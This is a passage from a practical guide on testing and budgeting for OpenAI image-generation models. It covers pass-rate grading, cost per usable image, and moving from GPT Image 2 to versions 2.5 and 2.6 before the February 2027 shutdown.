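The coffee seller could run this test in a day or two:

1. Collect 100 different prompts from real work, including the longest labels and every language the shop sells in.
2. Write down what counts as a pass before making any images. For a bag, that might be one bag, every word on the label correct and no extra text. For an edit, the model must make the change and leave the product alone.
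3. Generate each prompt once at low, medium and high quality, all at 1024 × 1024. Save the waiting time and token count for each.
4. Send the same prompts to a second supplier at medium quality and the same size. Set the quality explicitly, and time each request until the finished file arrives.
5. Give the files random names, mix them up and ask somebody who doesn't know the settings to mark each one pass or fail.

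The images cost about $27 at OpenAI's rates, plus $5 for the second supplier. Using Batch would halve OpenAI's part of the bill, but the measured waiting times would be useless. At a minute each, 400 images would take nearly seven hours if sent one at a time, so it's worth sending several at once, within each supplier's limits.

The grader should enlarge each picture and read the text letter by letter, because people tend to read the word they expect. It also helps to have a second person grade 20 of the images. If the two graders often disagree, the pass rule is too vague.

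Suppose 16 of the 100 medium-quality images fail. The true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 24%. This function calculates the range, which statisticians call a 95% Wilson interval:

```python
def failure_range(failed, total, z=1.96):
    p = failed / total
    middle = p + z**2 / (2 * total)
    spread = z * (p * (1 - p) / total + z**2 / (4 * total**2)) ** 0.5
    scale = 1 + z**2 / total
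    return (middle - spread) / scale, (middle + spread) / scale
```

With 4 failures in 25 images, the range would be 6% to 35%, which is too wide to be much use. Making four images from each of 25 prompts doesn't fully solve this, since images from the same prompt tend to fail together.

To compare suppliers, the seller should look only at prompts where one passed and the other failed. If the first supplier passes 12 of those and the second passes the other 4, that's only weak evidence that the first is better, because 16 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. Both claim to sell the same model, so a much larger gap would be a reason to check the files' dimensions and ask the weaker supplier what it's running.

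A recurring character needs a separate test. If the fox in the yellow raincoat has to appear in four matching pictures, the set is usable only if all four succeed. If each picture has an 84% chance of success and failures are independent, about half the sets would be usable.

### The cost of a usable image

The cost of a usable image is the price divided by the pass rate. At medium quality, with 84 of 100 images passing, that is:

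$$\frac{\$0.053}{0.84} \approx \$0.063$$

The uncertainty in the failure rate makes the plausible range about 5.9 to 7.0 cents.

Someone also has to check the images, and that can cost more than generating them. At $20 an hour, 15 seconds of checking adds 8.3 cents to every image, including the rejects. The pass rates for low and high quality in this table are made up to show the effect.

| Quality | Pass rate | Image cost per usable picture | With checking |
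|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | $0.010 | $0.149 |
| Medium | 84% | $0.063 | $0.162 |
| High | 92% | $0.229 | $0.320 |

Low quality is the cheapest here even though two in five images fail. Including the cost of checking, it stays cheaper than medium as long as at least about 55% of its images pass. High quality would cost 29 cents per usable image even if every image passed, so it makes sense only for work where medium rarely meets the standard, such as large prints with fine detail.

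The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to pass as the first, which won't be true for every prompt. The seller should rerun the failures two or three times. If a label keeps coming out wrong, it's cheaper to generate the bag with a blank label and add the words in a design program.

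## Staying on GPT Image 2 or moving to 2.5 or 2.6

OpenAI will shut GPT Image 2 down on 10 February 2027, so its customers have about nine weeks to choose a replacement. Most should test GPT Image 2.6 Flare first. All three versions have the same token rates, but a medium- or high-quality image from version 2.5 uses a quarter as many output tokens as one from GPT Image 2. Staying on GPT Image 2 until February makes sense for work that will be finished by then, but not for a new product.

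### What pinning the snapshot does

A developer can request the model as gpt-image-2 or as gpt-image-2-2026-04-21. The first name is an alias that OpenAI could point at a newer snapshot of GPT Image 2, which might change the developer's images even if their code stays the same. Using the dated name, known as pinning, prevents this because it always refers to the April version.

GPT Image 2 has only one snapshot, so its two names currently refer to the same model. Versions 2.5 and 2.6 have their own names, so a program that uses either GPT Image 2 name won't switch to them by accident.

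Features around a pinned model can still change, since OpenAI added the preview of transparent backgrounds to the dated snapshot too. Pinning also doesn't delay retirement, because both names stop working on the same day.

### The February shutdown

OpenAI announced the shutdown on 10 November, exactly three months ahead. That is its minimum notice for image models, while most other generally available models get six months. After a shutdown, OpenAI offers paid dedicated capacity only "in some cases", and customers have to ask its sales team for it.

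A program can look up the date itself:

```python
info = client.models.retrieve("gpt-image-2")
print(getattr(info, "shutdown_date", None))
```

Running this once a week for every model a product uses would catch the next retirement early. There will probably be one within a year or so, since GPT Image 1 lasted 18 months in the API, GPT Image 1.5 lasted eleven and a half, and GPT Image 2 will have lasted less than ten. In late November, endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, an independent list of retirement dates, had none for version 2.5 or 2.6.

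OpenAI emails its own customers about a shutdown, but a platform's customers depend on the platform to tell them. If the platform gets the model from OpenAI, requests should start failing on 10 February. Microsoft may set a different date on Foundry. A platform could also keep the old name and send requests to a newer model without telling customers, which would change the pictures and the bill. Customers should ask their platform what it plans to do.

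Older reassurances aren't much use here. In September, Grida's *GPT Image 2.5* (2026), a guide from a design software company, told users that GPT Image 2 would stay in Grida's catalogue. The guide said this was Grida's own decision, not OpenAI's, and Grida can't keep the model running itself.

### What the newer versions add

| | GPT Image 2 | GPT Image 2.5 | GPT Image 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One | Flare and Sunburst | Flare and Sunburst |
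| Quality settings | low, medium, high | Adds xhigh and max | Same as 2.5 |
| Complexity setting | No | No | low, medium, high |
| Transparent backgrounds | Preview only, apparently over | Yes | Yes |
| Marked-up edits | No | Yes, since November | Yes |
| SVG and GIF output | No | No | Yes |
| Shutdown date | 10 February 2027 | None announced | None announced |

In both 2.5 and 2.6, Flare is the smaller, faster model and Sunburst is for precise edits and fine detail. OpenAI's launch post says 2.5 Flare offers "higher-quality images than GPT‑Image‑2 at 50% lower latency", but the *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* calls Flare's quality "comparable" to GPT Image 2's and describes only Sunburst's as "higher". The guide's description is safer to plan around because 2.5 Flare has only a small lead on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

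**Complexity** controls how much the model plans before it draws, while quality controls how finely it renders the result. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* compares three pictures of a football team celebrating, made by Sunburst from one prompt. At low and medium complexity, a large banner stands in front of the players. At high, the lettering is in the stands and the foreground is clear. Both models default to high, which suits a busy poster, but OpenAI warns that it can slow a request and introduce unwanted changes, so a small edit should start at low. There is no separate fee for changing the setting.

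**Marked-up edits** let the customer circle the thing to change. The circle goes in a separate transparent PNG with the same dimensions as the photograph, and the prompt explains the change and asks the model to remove the circle. This could suit a website where shoppers point at the cushion they want in another colour. A request can't include both markup and a mask, and the feature works only through the image endpoints, not in the Responses API.

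SVG files store shapes instead of pixels, so a logo stays sharp at any size and a designer can recolour it. The API first makes an ordinary image, then a second model redraws it as shapes, and the customer pays for both steps. Only the generations endpoint can produce SVGs. GIFs can have up to 16 frames, and the default of nine frames at 200 milliseconds each gives a loop of 1.8 seconds.

### Same token rate, different price

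OpenAI kept the rate at $30 per million output tokens but changed how many tokens an image uses. These are the output costs for a 1024 × 1024 image. Grida recorded the medium and high figures for version 2.5 from OpenAI's calculator in September.

| Quality | GPT Image 2 | GPT Image 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 196 tokens ($0.006) | About the same |
| Medium | 1,756 tokens ($0.053) | 439 tokens ($0.013) |
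| High | 7,024 tokens ($0.211) | 1,756 tokens ($0.053) |

Charges for actual API calls support this. *GPT Image 2.5 API* (2026), from the reseller Segmind, describes 14 test calls and calculates the tokens each one used from its cost. Flare and Sunburst used the same number of tokens at every size and quality compared. At low quality they used 200 tokens, the same as GPT Image 2. At medium and high quality, they used about a quarter as many tokens as GPT Image 2 at every size Segmind had tested on both versions.

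Segmind calls this a fourfold cut, which is true of the tokens but may overstate the improvement. A high-quality image on 2.5 uses as many tokens as a medium-quality one on GPT Image 2, including at landscape and 4K sizes, apart from the four extra tokens in all of Segmind's counts. So OpenAI may have partly renamed the settings and put the most expensive work under xhigh and max. OpenAI warns that the same quality label doesn't mean the same image quality on different models, so a shop would do better to compare pictures and prices than labels.

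The output_tokens function from the section on OpenAI's rates gives a rough estimate for version 2.5 if the quality numbers 16, 48 and 96 are replaced with 16, 24 and 48. These replacements are inferred from a handful of counts. The numbers for xhigh and max would have to come from OpenAI's calculator.

The shop that makes 10,000 medium-quality square images a month would pay about $135 on version 2.5, down from $530. It could instead switch to high quality and keep paying $530.

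Version 2.6 seems to count output tokens differently from both GPT Image 2 and 2.5. The opening example for 2.6 in OpenAI's calculator is 823 output tokens, or 2.5 cents. No quality number in the GPT Image 2 formula gives 823 at any of the sizes OpenAI lists as popular. If the example is a medium-quality square, which is only a guess, version 2.6 costs nearly twice as much as 2.5 and less than half as much as GPT Image 2. Generating one medium-quality square image with 2.6 would test this.

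Resellers have changed their prices too. Segmind charged 22 cents for a high-quality square image from GPT Image 2 in April and 26.4 cents by September. For version 2.5, it charged 25% more than OpenAI's token rates in September.

### Speed and edits

In Segmind's tests, a high-quality square image took 152.8 seconds on GPT Image 2 and 21.9 seconds on 2.5 Flare. Segmind used different prompts on different days, and the "high" setting may no longer mean the same amount of work, so this isn't a fair test of the "up to 50%" speed improvement OpenAI claims. Sunburst took 33.2 seconds to make the same image as Flare and cost the same.

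The extra time may be worth it for edits. Segmind asked both models to change two lines of text on a bottle label, then compared every pixel outside that area with the original. Flare had visibly changed 31.2% of them and Sunburst 19.1%. Both models also turned the yellow fruit on the label orange. Adding a mask to the Sunburst edit made no difference. Segmind tested only one picture and didn't run the same edit on GPT Image 2, so the test can't show whether editing has improved. A shop that needs the label to stay identical still has to paste the original back in.

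### What a move could break

Version 2.5 launched without Batch API support. OpenAI has since added half-price rows for 2.5 and 2.6 to its price page, which almost certainly means that Batch now accepts both. But the changelog entry for 2.6 lists only the generations and edits endpoints, so it's worth sending a test batch of two or three images before moving a catalogue.

**The Responses API.** OpenAI released version 2.5 for both the Responses image tool and the image endpoints, but announced 2.6 only for the image endpoints. A conversational design assistant can move to 2.5 now, but its developer should confirm that 2.6 works in the tool before planning around it.

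A firm that must keep its data in Europe could be left without an OpenAI image model in February unless OpenAI makes a newer version eligible for regional processing. The firm should ask OpenAI now whether it plans to do so.

A particular look is the hardest thing to replace. In the forum thread *Gpt-image-1 deprecation may break the visual identity of my game project*, a developer expected to have to regenerate a game's entire set of monster cards, because new cards from another model wouldn't match the old ones. They also worried that the next model would be retired. A game studio in this position should finish any matching set before the shutdown and keep the best pictures as style references for the next model. The references may bring new pictures close to the old style, but they won't reproduce it exactly.

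### Which platforms have the newer models

fal had version 2.5 within a day of its release. Grida's users could reach it with a fal key by 9 September, for generating, editing and transparent backgrounds. Pai, in *GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst*, also repeats fal's description of that model. Both sources cover only 2.5, so a fal customer should check its model list for 2.6.

Artlist (2026), which sells access to several image models, was offering GPT Image 2.6 four days after OpenAI released it. Its version included SVG and GIF output, but its quality settings went only up to high. Platforms may not offer all of a model's features, so customers should check for the settings they need.

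It's less clear whether Pixazo and Pollo AI carry either version. Their customers should ask for a date and a price, and test a second supplier if they don't have a firm answer by early January.

### How to move

1. Save a baseline while GPT Image 2 still works. Keep the prompts, reference images, masks and settings together with the finished pictures, token counts and waiting times. The 100 prompts from the previous section would do.
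2. Choose the first model to try. OpenAI suggests 2.6 Flare if GPT Image 2 already does the job, and 2.6 Sunburst if it falls short on something difficult.
3. Change only the model name. Keep the same size, quality and file format, and leave complexity unset.
4. Grade the new pictures by the same pass rule as the old ones, and compare the tokens and waiting times.
5. Adjust one setting at a time. If labels are in the wrong place, try another complexity level. If small text is blurred, raise the quality.
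6. Send a small share of real requests to the new model, and increase it if the failure rate and the cost per usable picture hold up.

This function, which uses the client and prompt from the coffee bag example, covers the third step and the measurements for the fourth:

```python
import base64, time

def trial(model, prompt, name):
    start = time.time()
    r = client.images.generate(model=model, prompt=prompt,
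                               size="1024x1024", quality="medium")
    seconds = time.time() - start
    with open(f"{name}-{model}.png", "wb") as f:
        f.write(base64.b64decode(r.data[0].b64_json))
    return r.usage.output_tokens, round(seconds, 1)

for model in ("gpt-image-2", "gpt-image-2.6-flare"):
    print(model, trial(model, prompt, "bag"))
```

The second line it prints would also show what a medium-quality square costs on version 2.6.

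GPT Image 2 can serve as the fallback until 10 February. After that, version 2.5 is the obvious substitute if 2.6 has a fault, so it's worth running the same test on 2.5. It's a weaker long-term choice, because OpenAI recommends only 2.6 as the replacement for GPT Image 2 and may retire 2.5 before 2.6.

### When to stay for now

A shop in its Christmas sales season has little reason to change a model that works. It can save its baseline this month and test in January, which leaves almost six weeks. Staying also makes sense for a catalogue that will be finished by the end of January, or for a set of illustrations that have to match.

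Cost is a reason to move soon. A shop that spends $530 a month on medium-quality images could save nearly $400 of that by moving to 2.5, if the new images pass the same test. New products should start on 2.6 rather than GPT Image 2, or on 2.5 if they need the Responses API.
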